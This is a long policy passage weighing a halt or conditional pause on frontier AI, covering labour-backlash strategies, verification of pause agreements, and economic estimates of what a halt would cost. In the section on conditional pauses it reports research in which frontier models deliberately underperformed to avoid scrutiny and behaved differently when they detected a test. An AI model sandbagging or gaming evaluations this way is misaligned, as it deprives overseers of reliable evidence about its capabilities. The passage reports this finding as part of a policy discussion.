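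The plan depends on automation happening quickly. If it is gradual, new jobs appear, governments buy off discontent with small concessions, and workers who lose out may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might temporarily support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as taxes on AI use or a universal basic income. They admit that this is "ethically dubious", but consider it better than exploiting accidents, because societies generally allow firms to replace workers with machines and most people gain from it in the long run.

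Mass unemployment could also make catastrophe more likely. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that it might leave more skilled people willing to use AI for atrocities. It might also provoke an authoritarian backlash. That would make the cooperation needed for a ban less likely and raise tensions between states, which could increase the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Workers are also unlikely to trust allies who helped automate their jobs, so the plan would require one group to promote automation while another organized the workers' backlash, and it could collapse if the public found out.

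Much of the argument holds without that scheme, because a labor movement could still oppose frontier AI if job losses are coming anyway. A harder problem is that the workers' most direct demand would be to keep AI out of their workplaces. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves expect a ban on deployment to fail, because investors could keep funding more powerful systems until the ban broke down. To produce a halt, the movement would have to demand an end to research that had not yet eliminated any jobs.

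Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labor unrest permanently banning automation in an industry. The Luddites, who fought textile machinery in England, failed. The closest case they offer is New Jersey's continuing ban on self-service gasoline, which they trace to worries about automation. They also doubt that unrest would cross borders, since angry American workers have little influence on Chinese policy, and a country that kept its AI would expect to grow faster than those that gave it up. The rapid automation that angers workers also embeds AI throughout the economy, which makes it harder to remove. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure whether the anger or the dependence would have the stronger effect.

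The backlash could also come too late, because companies can build a dangerous model well before most employers have reorganized around AI. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that developers need enormous investment, and that investors will want to see profitable products before they pay for the next model. If they are right, widespread automation should come before AI that threatens human survival. But investors have already put large sums into data centers in expectation of revenue that does not yet exist. AI companies are also automating their own programming faster than most employers are automating any of their work, so AI could take over AI research while most other workers still have their jobs.

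### A pause agreed in advance

A conditional pause is meant to avoid having to choose between stopping too early and preparing too late. Governments or companies agree now to stop development if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, and to resume only when the developer can demonstrate that the danger is under control. The trigger might be a model succeeding at most of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help.

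An agreement to pause once there is evidence of serious danger should be easier to get than an immediate halt, because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. Many people who would reject a ban on today's models could accept that companies should not build very dangerous ones. Researchers would also have stronger models to study when the pause began, and the evidence that triggered it might persuade people to extend it.

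Bostrom's model supports part of this reasoning. When developers do not know how dangerous a system is but can test it, the best plan is to base the deployment date on test results instead of fixing it in advance. They can deploy early if the system keeps passing, but must wait longer if it keeps failing. This plan helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The results may not be clear enough for that. Bostrom assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk would pass a test four times out of five, and one with a 10% risk nine times out of ten. Such tests can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish these two. Real tests may be worse, because a model can behave differently when it detects one. Cappelen and colleagues cite research in which frontier models performed below their true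 ability to avoid closer scrutiny.

A company facing a pause that would cost it billions of dollars would have a strong reason to dispute a doubtful result. Negotiators could allow for this by setting the trigger well below the level they think dangerous. But a lower trigger would make companies stop sooner, and if it were low enough, the agreement would meet the same opposition as an early halt. The condition for resuming is just as difficult. Matthew Barnett sees no current way to prove a new AI system safe, and doubts that developers could meet a strict standard of proof even in decades. A pause meant to be temporary might then become permanent by default, much as Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident became part of a complete phase-out.

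Rival states would also need to trust each other's tests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors must confirm that the model they test is the one the developer uses, without exposing its secrets. Most of the methods the paper reviewed for checking compliance needed years of research and development. Governments that agreed on a trigger but did none of this research could have few ways to enforce the pause when the trigger was reached.

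Strong political will could make up for some of that delay. Scher and Thiergart find that states can often replace unfinished technology with greater access, for instance by letting foreign inspectors count chips and install cameras in data centers. They think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon. A frightened government might grant access that it would refuse today, which partly answers Peter Barnett's worry that a late halt could fail despite overwhelming public support. But inspectors would still have to find undeclared chips and copies of models that had already spread.

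## The case that growing dependence is a reason not to halt

Some opponents of a halt agree that stopping AI will become more disruptive every year, and conclude that it will also become less justified. If hospitals, laboratories and factories come to rely on AI because it is useful, the growing disruption reflects the good that a halt would undo.

### The comparison with electricity

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* directs this argument at people who call themselves pro-technology and pro-growth but make an exception for AI. The exception looks small while AI contributes little to the economy. But in simple growth models, AI that can substitute for human labor makes economies grow ten times faster or more, because they can build more workers instead of waiting for people to be born and trained. Nearly all improvements in living standards would then come from AI, so stopping it would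 be close to stopping technology altogether. The essay compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have threatened progress in most other technologies too.

The more AI contributes to growth, the more output a halt would lose. Suppose, using invented figures, that an economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. If AI adds one percentage point, a ten-year halt that removed this contribution would leave the economy about 9% smaller than it would otherwise have been. If AI adds 28 points, the same halt would leave the economy at less than a tenth of the size it would otherwise have reached.

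A halt might not end all of AI's contribution to growth. One reader of the essay predicted that growth would still rise above 5% a year if AI stopped improving at 2027 levels, because companies would keep adapting it to robots and other uses. The essay's author was very skeptical, and noted that most pause proposals restrict chips, which robot makers also need for training. But the author accepted that a shortage of data holds robotics back more than a shortage of chips does, so a halt would slow progress in robotics less than in chatbots.

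The comparison with 1880 is also weaker evidence about dependence than it seems. Hardly anyone relied on electricity then, and Thomas Edison did not open his first commercial power station in New York until 1882. Stopping would have disrupted very little, and the loss would have been decades of growth. That is an argument against an early halt with no end date, whereas a ten-year pause would only have delayed refrigerators and electric motors.

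Delay matters most to those who prioritize people alive today. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) supports faster AI largely because he expects it to benefit billions of living people through faster medical progress and much greater prosperity.

Electricity's dangers also differed from those of AI. *The old AI*, an amateur history of early electricity regulation that warns of likely errors, observes that both technologies have some harmless uses and some risky ones. Regulators can deal with such risks one use at a time, but they could not do so with an AI system that escaped human control, whatever its developer had built it for. Critics of the electricity comparison therefore replied that people should accept slower growth if it notably reduces the chance that everyone dies.

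The essay answers that new technologies have destroyed people's worlds before. Farming brought wars, slavery and population replacement that wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures, yet few people today wish nobody had invented it. The author expects humans and AIs to coexist peacefully, but thinks that even if humanity died out, the lives of the AIs that followed would have value. One critic objected that the first farmers wanted bread and did not know they were risking their own replacement. Another pointed out that most hunter-gatherers never chose farming, and that farmers outnumbered and displaced them. The author replied that most of humanity is not choosing to develop AI either, which is true but makes the risk harder to justify. Anyone who would not trade human survival for a flourishing population of AIs still has to judge how likely extinction is and how much growth is worth giving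 up to avoid it.

### Leicht's case for staying on the present path

In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), Anton Leicht argues that even people who care mainly about catastrophe, and would accept large economic losses to prevent one, should oppose a pause. His reason is that AI is developing under unusually good conditions that might not return.

He names three. First, developers have little unused computing capacity, so a clever idea cannot suddenly produce a far more capable system without more chips. The need for chips slows progress enough for people to respond to problems as they arise, and it limits the frontier to companies with huge data centers, which regulators can find. Second, several private companies share the lead, so competition for staff and customers restrains each of them somewhat. Third, liberal democracies control most of the supply chain, which gives their lawmakers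 power over the technology.

Leicht does not think these conditions guarantee safety, but he does not want to "reshuffle the deck". Investors who lost money in a halt might not fund the next attempt, leaving it to others. Governments, which were slow to notice the present race, would notice another one sooner. Leicht thinks the heavy investment that supporters of an early halt see as an obstacle helps keep AI development visible and open to democratic control.

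A supporter of a global pause replied that a pause is meant to buy time to improve the situation, and that Leicht had treated it as if it would reset conditions at random, with the same odds as before. The supporter added that Leicht's list left out some bad conditions, such as the fact that nobody has solved alignment. On this view, competition drives companies to race, and it hardly matters which country wins if the winner cannot control what it has built.

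Leicht doubts that the AI companies' finances would survive a pause, but he argues that everyone would still know advanced AI was possible. Companies and governments that wanted it would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones designed to avoid regulators' notice. The next race might then need fewer chips, and governments might run it from the start.

This is a serious problem for any halt that allows research to continue, and one reason MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. But AI may not stay easy to track if development continues, because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number of chips a capable model needs. Leicht's first condition may therefore disappear even without a halt, though the pace may differ.

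### The halt that politics might produce

Leicht also argues that the halt that campaigners could get would be much worse than the one they want. He sees support for a pause in the United States mainly on the populist left and right. Some of these supporters fear extinction, but many more worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Because those causes have bigger constituencies, safety advocates would lose out when the coalition compromised. They might get a domestic pause without a ban on chip exports, or limits on releasing models but not on how companies use them internally.

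Timing would make this worse, because politicians would want a victory before the next presidential primaries and an enforceable treaty would take far longer. Leicht expects them to pass the domestic part and promise to sort out the rest later. Computing power, money and talent would then move abroad, out of reach of American voters. Even a treaty could fail if one capable country stayed out, because AI developers would have somewhere to go. A government might stay out to attract their investment, or because its voters disliked America.

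The pause supporter thought that American national security officials would strongly oppose a one-sided pause, and that the president would veto it or try to negotiate an international one. Leicht found this too convenient, because it required officials powerful enough to delay a popular law for months or years but not powerful or interested enough to kill it. He also could not see how a campaign would persuade 60 senators but not the president.

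Leicht's critic made a similar complaint about him, since his feared scenario depends on safety advocates being strong enough to help bring about a pause but too weak to shape it. Leicht's scenario seems the less surprising of the two, because small coalition partners often help pass laws they do not get to write.

A one-sided halt could still be useful if it were brief. Lifland wants the United States to pause before talks with China, partly to show that it is serious about a deal. Since Scher and colleagues put the American lead at around six months, the talks would have to move quickly. The plan also needs a government that can restart development if the talks fail, but the politicians Leicht describes have just campaigned on stopping it.

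By November, Leicht had become less sure that Washington would refuse to act. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) still calls a pause a likely blunder, but expects the United States to try to slow AI down before long. He thinks both Congress and the executive branch could be willing to act without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a better method, the government might shut down a laboratory or two, or ban new models. He therefore wants people to work out three gentler methods in advance: limiting the resources for AI development, requiring developers to pass safety standards before they continue, and capping how much progress they may make in a given time.

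This makes his March prediction that a pause would fail politically look weaker, but it makes his worry about crude, one-sided action look stronger. It also brings his practical advice closer to that in Peter Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch".

### Resilience as an alternative

In March Leicht had proposed a slower route to safety. Governments would first require companies to be open about their models and protect whistleblowers. They would then build a market of independent auditors, and finally write narrow rules to fix the problems the auditors found. The pause supporter asked what would happen if the auditors found that a system was too dangerous. The plan would then need some way to stop it.

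Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus less on what happens inside the laboratories. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not think society can rely on making models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They want much more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and failures and keep functioning. They call it the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

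Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform institutions so that people get the benefits of AI. For example, AI may help scientists discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether regulators could speed up testing, perhaps with computer simulations. They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they object to people who treat preserving existing arrangements as a goal in itself. In their view, people who oppose self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers are doing this.

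This approach assumes AI will change society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and objects to treating AI as something like a separate species. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, and rejects giving low priority to risks that seem speculative.

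Some evidence supports Kapoor and colleagues. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Those results cover this year's models, and the team plans to repeat the tests as models improve. Even if change is slow, resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from, and protects much less against permanently losing control of an AI system.

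Resilience could also make a halt easier. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. The trained staff and fallback systems that protect an electricity company against a faulty model or a cyberattack would also help it cope if the government ordered it to switch its AI off.

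### Harder to achieve and worse to achieve

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", two claims that need different evidence. AI's great benefits and the possibility of building it safely are reasons not to want a pause, but they do not show that a pause is infeasible. His worry that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first is an objection to a pause that those states do not join, so it depends on whether a joint pause is feasible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so his opposition depends heavily on how dangerous he thinks AI is.

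*AI pause will likely backfire* makes two independent claims about a global pause. The first is that a pause is unlikely ever to achieve its supporters' goals. The second is that even a successful pause would do more harm than good, because the powers needed to enforce it could lead to permanent global tyranny.

Dependence can make a halt harder to achieve without making it a much worse policy, or the reverse. Showing that it makes a halt harder requires evidence about who would lose, how well organized they are, and whether governments have given way to such groups before. To show that it makes a halt a worse policy, one has to add up everyone's losses, including those of people with no influence, and compare them with the danger that the halt would remove.

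A company's losses from a halt can be a poor guide to society's. Suppose a company expects $5 billion in profit from its next model, including $4 billion that it would take from a rival. It stands to lose $5 billion from a halt, but the two companies together would lose only $1 billion, not counting losses to customers. Society's losses can also exceed those of companies. Patients who would have benefited from an undiscovered drug may die because of a halt, but they cannot campaign against it because nobody knows who they are.

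Dependence can also make AI seem to have done more good than it has. Suppose the bank that replaced its fraud investigators with AI used to lose $50 million a year to fraud and now loses $30 million. Leaving wages aside, AI has made the bank $20 million a year better off. But with neither the investigators nor the AI, it would lose $200 million a year. Giving up the AI would therefore cost the bank $170 million a year until it could rebuild its team, more than eight times what it gained from AI.

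A government deciding whether to switch the system off should count the $170 million loss. But most of that loss comes from no longer having the investigators, and the bank could have avoided it by keeping some of them. If such losses counted as proof of AI's value, a company could strengthen the case for its product by making customers forget how to manage without it. Someone who foresees the problem has a reason to halt earlier, or at least to pay for a fallback.

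Growing dependence makes a halt less justified only if the danger a halt would remove does not grow as fast. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, in which case a halt would prevent little. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a halt could be justified even in a society that relied heavily on AI.

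## What a halt would cost the economy

Economists who modeled an end to the AI boom in autumn 2026 mostly expect growth to slow by a few tenths of a percentage point, without a recession. Some opponents of a halt, by contrast, think the American economy can no longer afford one. The blogger Noah Smith makes a version of this argument in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, which treats data center construction as the "one thing keeping us afloat right now". The economists modeled a boom that ends because investors lose confidence, and a government-ordered halt could do more or less damage than that.

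### Spending and debt

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on data centers and other lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry seriously slows down. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts' forecast of 2027 spending by these four and Oracle rose from $495 billion in September 2025 to $1,131 billion by October 2026.

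Some of this money goes to Amazon's warehouses or to data centers outside the United States. The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that companies spend about $840 billion a year in the United States on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them. That is 2.5% of GDP, more than the country spent on telecom networks during the dot-com boom.

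The big technology companies used to pay for nearly all of this out of their profits. That changed in late 2025, when their capital spending began to exceed the cash from their operations and they raised over $100 billion of new debt, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog. Chicago Booth (2026) reports that they sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and had passed the 2025 total by the middle of 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter.

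Much of the borrowing does not appear in the technology companies' own accounts. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, describes a common arrangement in which a separate company builds the data center and borrows from private lenders. The technology company takes a minority stake and promises to rent the building for years. Meta, for example, has committed to pay 20% of the $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, which leaves its partners to raise about $33 billion. Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029.

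The lenders include private-credit funds, insurers and pension funds. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Data Centers*, warns that such arrangements increase total debt and make the risks harder to see, while the technology firms keep their good credit ratings. So a halt could cost money for people who have never thought of themselves as investors in AI, and nobody has a full list of them. The technology firms have also committed to large future purchases. At the end of September 2026, Google's commitments alone came to $924 billion for equipment, computing capacity and energy.

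### Why estimates of AI's share of growth differ

The best-known estimate of AI's importance to the economy is Furman's, which attributes 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information-processing equipment and software (Fortune, 2025). At the other extreme, the research firm Pantheon found that AI-related sectors supplied only 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% growth in the first three quarters of that year, or about an eighth (Fortune, 2026).

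Most of the gap comes from imports. GDP measures what a country produces, but investment includes everything companies buy, wherever it was made, so statisticians have to subtract imports. Suppose a small country's GDP rises by $200 million in a year when a company spends $120 million on a data center, with $100 million going to servers from Taiwan and $20 million to local builders. AI accounts for 60% of the country's growth if you count gross spending, but only 10% if you subtract the servers. The 10% figure is the right one for estimating how much domestic production would have been lost if the company had not built.

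Three Bank of Italy economists, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), found in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to US growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and almost 0.3 points after. Net of imports, it accounted for about 20% of growth over the first nine months of the year. When they counted what technology companies produced instead of what companies invested, the share for the first half of the year rose to 40%, partly because this method includes the services that finished data centers sell.

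The choice of period also matters. US GDP shrank slightly in the first quarter of 2025, so growth over the first half of the year was small and almost any contribution looked large by comparison. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), found that the net contribution varies considerably from quarter to quarter because imports rise sharply in some quarters and offset much of the investment.

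The most quoted figure of late 2026 comes from the investment firm Apollo, whose *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes about 1.3 percentage points of growth over the last three quarters to AI investment, out of roughly 2% total. It mentions no deduction for imports. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) repeated the number but replaced the three-quarter period with "recent U.S. economic growth", which a reader could easily take for an annual rate.

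The Goldman Sachs figures come from an October 26 client note by its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, covered in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Hatzius expects AI's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, although AI investment is still rising. The boost can shrink while investment rises because it depends on how much spending increases each year. The damage from a halt depends on total spending. If companies spent $840 billion every year from now on, AI investment would add nothing to growth, but a halt could still take away the $840 billion.

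Even a correct net share overstates what the economy would lose, because some of the workers, electricity and credit would go to other uses. Furman said in 2025 that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13% after adjusting for costs, which is some sign that the boom is crowding out other investment.

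### Furman's simulation

In November 2026 Furman tried to account for these offsetting effects with FRB/US, a model of 284 equations that Federal Reserve staff have used since 1996. As Furman explains in *What If?*, the model first reproduces what happened, quarter by quarter, then runs again with one thing changed, in this case the data center boom. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect. Anthropic's Claude ran the simulations under Furman's direction.

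Furman defines the boom as spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. The simulation assumes that 75% of it went to imports, with import shares of close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. In the model, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates when the economy overheats, and people base their expectations on past data rather than on guesses about what AI will do. Furman excludes any productivity gains.

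Simple arithmetic reproduces the main result. The extra spending equals 1.3% of GDP, and if 75% of it goes abroad, the 25% that stays is about 0.3% of GDP. In dollars, companies spend about $440 billion a year more than the old trend, of which $330 billion buys imports and $110 billion buys American goods and work. The full model also gives 0.3%, which suggests that higher interest rates roughly offset the extra consumer spending by people who earn the $110 billion.

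| Scenario | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data center boom alone, third quarter of 2026 | 0.3% higher | 0.1 point lower |
| Boom plus rise in AI stocks, third quarter of 2026 | 0.6% higher | 0.3 point lower |
| Boom alone, spending steady at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | 0.45% higher | 0.25 point lower |
| Boom alone, spending up by 0.5% of GDP each year, end of 2028 | 0.7% higher | 0.35 point lower |

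If the boom ended and the stock gains vanished, the effects in the model would roughly reverse, but faster than they built up. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. For comparison, US GDP fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007–2009.

How much more expensive a halt becomes with waiting depends on whether spending keeps growing, as the last two rows of the table show. If spending levels off, losing it at the end of 2028 would cost the economy only slightly more than losing it now. If spending keeps climbing, the loss would be more than twice what it would be now, though still less than 1% of GDP.

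A halt might push spending below its old trend, since companies with too many servers would stop buying new ones for a while. If they bought nothing at all, and three quarters of the whole $840 billion would also have gone abroad, American producers would lose about $210 billion in orders, or 0.6% of GDP, not counting any effect on stock prices or on shops and restaurants near the building sites.

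### Falling stock prices

According to Furman, spending by people whose shares have risen accounts for about as much of the boom's economic effect as the data centers do. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared, so a halt that disappointed their shareholders would affect the whole market.

On Econbrowser, the economist Menzie Chinn offers a simple way to estimate how much a stock market fall would reduce consumption. A Banque de France study found that Americans spend about 2.7 cents more for every extra dollar of stock wealth. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall would reduce consumption by about $81 billion, or 0.24% of GDP. Goldman estimates that gains in AI stocks added a similar amount, 0.25% of GDP, to consumer spending over the past year. Since consumption had been growing at 2.5% a year, Chinn does not think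 the loss would make GDP shrink.

If households cut spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose, a $20 trillion fall in the stock market would reduce consumption by $540 billion, or 1.6% of GDP. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026), two economists at the Atlanta Fed, model declines of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They project drops in consumption that are large by historical standards, and find that households now respond more strongly to changes in stock wealth than they used to. The S&P 500 has fallen by more than 25% five times since the middle of the last century. A 50% fall is much rarer, but an international ban on building better AI would be an unusual shock and could cause one.

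Furman's and Chinn's results therefore depend heavily on how far prices fall, which neither tries to predict for a halt. Chinn adds that a disorderly fall would create uncertainty, which makes people and companies put off spending, but he writes "So who knows" about that possibility.

### Who else would lose, and what would soften the loss

Other forecasters agree with Furman on the order of magnitude. The consultancy Capital Economics estimates that a retreat from AI investment would cut US growth by about 0.3 percentage points (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026). University of Hawaiʻi economists also conclude that the US would be growing more slowly without the AI boom but would not be in recession (UH News, *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom*, 2026).

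The imports that protect American GDP are other countries' exports, and Capital Economics expects Taiwan and Korea to suffer more than the United States. Taiwan's TSMC makes many of the most advanced AI chips, while the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard kind of memory chip. Many finished servers reach the United States from Mexico and Vietnam. If the $330 billion of extra imports disappeared, these economies, which are much smaller than America's, would lose the orders. Asian investors felt some of this exposure in November 2026, when a fall in technology shares put the region's chip stocks on course for their worst week since March 2020, EconoTimes reported.

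The United States could replace much of its own loss. In *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, Josh Bivens expects that losing AI spending would put upward pressure on unemployment. He recommends the standard response to any recession, which is for the government to spend more and the central bank to cut interest rates. The Federal Reserve would have room to cut. In Furman's simulation, the boom and the rise in AI stocks have pushed its main interest rate up by about 0.35 percentage points.

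Ending the boom would also ease pressure on some prices. Carollo, Crane and colleagues found that demand from data centers has raised the price of memory chips and other inputs (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff paper 2026-074, 2026). Together with higher software prices, these increases have raised overall inflation. Long-term interest rates have also risen about one percentage point since early 2026, which Hatzius attributes partly to AI borrowing and government deficits. He expects the rise to reduce GDP by 0.6% if it lasts. Cheaper loans after a halt would help builders of houses and factories, though they would need time to hire people and start work.

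### Stranded data centers

A data center is stranded if it can no longer earn back what it cost. Whether a halt would strand many of them depends on the rent their owners could still charge. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that installing one rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips, including its share of the building and cooling, costs about $4.5 million. Large cloud companies advertise such a rack for rent at $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and it costs about $0.2 million a year to run. At the lower price, the rack pays for itself in under nine months.

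These are advertised prices from a time of shortage, and the rack earns this much only if it is always rented. Suppose a halt released so many chips from training that the price fell by 80%, to $1.3 million a year. The rack would then need four years to recover its cost, still within the six years Google expects its servers to last. If it also stood idle half the time, it would need at least eight years and would probably wear out or become obsolete first. Interest on the loan would lengthen both periods.

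After a halt on training, owners could probably still rent out many of the chips for inference, and older chips can move to easier tasks. Capital Economics expects data centers already under construction to go ahead if demand for AI services holds up, which would spread the adjustment over time. A halt on use would also remove the customers for those services. The data center buildings last longer than the chips (seven to 40 years in Google's accounts) and could house other computers, but demand for those might not grow fast enough. After the 1990s, much of the optical fiber that telecom companies had laid stayed unused.

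Owners and lenders would share the losses according to their contracts. A technology firm that has promised to rent a data center for years may have to pay even if it has no use for it, so lenders are fairly safe as long as the firm is. Weaker borrowers are more exposed, as are loans for equipment that does not exist yet. For example, Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced roughly $44 billion of notes in November 2026 to buy chips for SpaceX, and the leases begin only after delivery in the first half of 2027. A halt before then would raise the question of who has to pay for the chips.

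### How a legal halt differs from a slump

In an ordinary slump, companies cut back at different times, and investors who think the market has overreacted can buy. A legal halt would apply to every company on the same day, and if it had no end date, investors would have little reason to expect a recovery. Stock prices could therefore fall further than in the forecasts. Capital Economics treats restrictions on data center development as a separate risk to investment. A government could limit the damage by announcing a halt in advance or compensating lenders. If it stopped only training, companies might keep building data centers to run existing models, in which case spending would fall by less than in Furman's reversal.

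The models also simulate financial panics poorly. Furman says that FRB/US handles the financial system and supply chains poorly, and that it may understate effects because its estimates come from calm periods. In a panic, lenders who cannot tell which insurers and funds hold bad data center debt stop lending to all of them, and healthy companies run out of cash. The hidden borrowing that Van Nieuwerburgh describes makes this more plausible. Capital Economics points out that banks' own borrowing was more central to the housing crisis of the 2000s than it is to the AI boom, and Bivens does not expect an AI-driven financial crisis, "at least not yet". These views are less reassuring for a halt in 2028, after two more years of borrowing.

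None of these estimates includes the productivity gains that a halt would prevent. So far, that omission makes little difference to the current year's GDP. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on jobs and productivity are still small, and that most of the recent improvement in US productivity began before generative AI could have caused it. But they think large and lasting effects are likely.

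### If AI comes to produce much of GDP

Today, a halt would mainly reduce demand. Companies would order fewer servers and shareholders would spend less, but factories, offices and shops could produce as much as before, and governments know how to get people spending again. If AI did much of the country's work, a halt on its use would reduce supply. The government could hand out money, but with fewer goods and services to buy, prices would rise.

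A training-only halt would cost the economy the growth that better models would have brought. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and rates above 10% extremely unlikely. If AI raised growth from 2% to 4.5% and a halt removed the whole increase, GDP would be about 2.4% lower after one year than without the halt, and 11% lower after five. The actual loss would be smaller, because existing models would still bring some of that growth. Furman's estimate of the loss for the present boom is 0.6%, and that loss would fade as the economy adjusted.

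Investment will probably become more concentrated in AI before output does. *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (Kotlikoff, 2026) reports a forecast that AI will make up more than half of US net domestic investment by 2028 and two thirds by 2030. Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall in 2028. If Capital Economics is right, a halt in 2029 might disrupt construction less than a halt today but cost more in lost production, because the data centers would be finished and in use.

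Capital spending is therefore a poor measure of how much the economy depends on AI's output. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in industries that are highly exposed to AI, such as finance and information, than in construction or transport. By mid-2026 the trends in the two groups had not clearly diverged. Apollo's *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data* finds no effect yet on total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined.

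Employment may show a change sooner. Soto and colleagues would take a sustained shift in hiring, layoffs or unemployment among exposed workers as a sign that AI was beginning to transform the wider economy. Goldman already finds slower job growth and higher unemployment in US non-manufacturing industries where more firms use AI. This is only a correlation, and firms in struggling industries may adopt AI to save money. If productivity in the same industries also began to grow faster than elsewhere, that would be much stronger evidence that AI was doing work whose loss would harm the economy.

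## What happens when people and firms lose an AI service

A hospital that uses AI for a single task can depend on it more than a translator who uses a chatbot fifty times a day. The translator might lose only an afternoon if the chatbot disappeared, because a rival chatbot does the job equally well. The hospital might have to cancel surgery if it lost the AI that schedules its operating rooms and nobody there still knew how to draw up the schedule by hand. Surveys measure how much people use AI, but dependence shows up only when they lose a service, which has not happened often.

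### How widely and how heavily people use AI

About a quarter of American businesses use AI. In the Census Bureau's survey, conducted every two weeks, the share using AI in any business function rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six surveys and found that the share was 40.7% among businesses with 250 or more employees. Earlier figures are not comparable because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". The figure for large businesses was about 12% in September 2025 under that question, and about 30% by February 2026 under the broader one.

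Surveys of workers give higher numbers. Gallup found in August 2026 that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), compares three results from late 2025: 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, and 78% of the workforce was at firms that had adopted it. These can all be true because large firms employ more people and are more likely to adopt AI. If one firm with 900 workers uses AI and nine firms with ten workers each do not, 10% of firms have adopted it, but 91% of workers are at a firm that has.

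Most of this use is light. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by most of the people who do them. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) finds that even frequent users mostly report no change in mental effort, although they spend less time searching and writing.

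Judging by these averages, most workplaces could probably manage without AI today, but a few may not be able to. Use is heaviest in computing, where 85% of information security analysts and 82% of network administrators use AI. Many other people's work would stop if those two groups could not do their jobs.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

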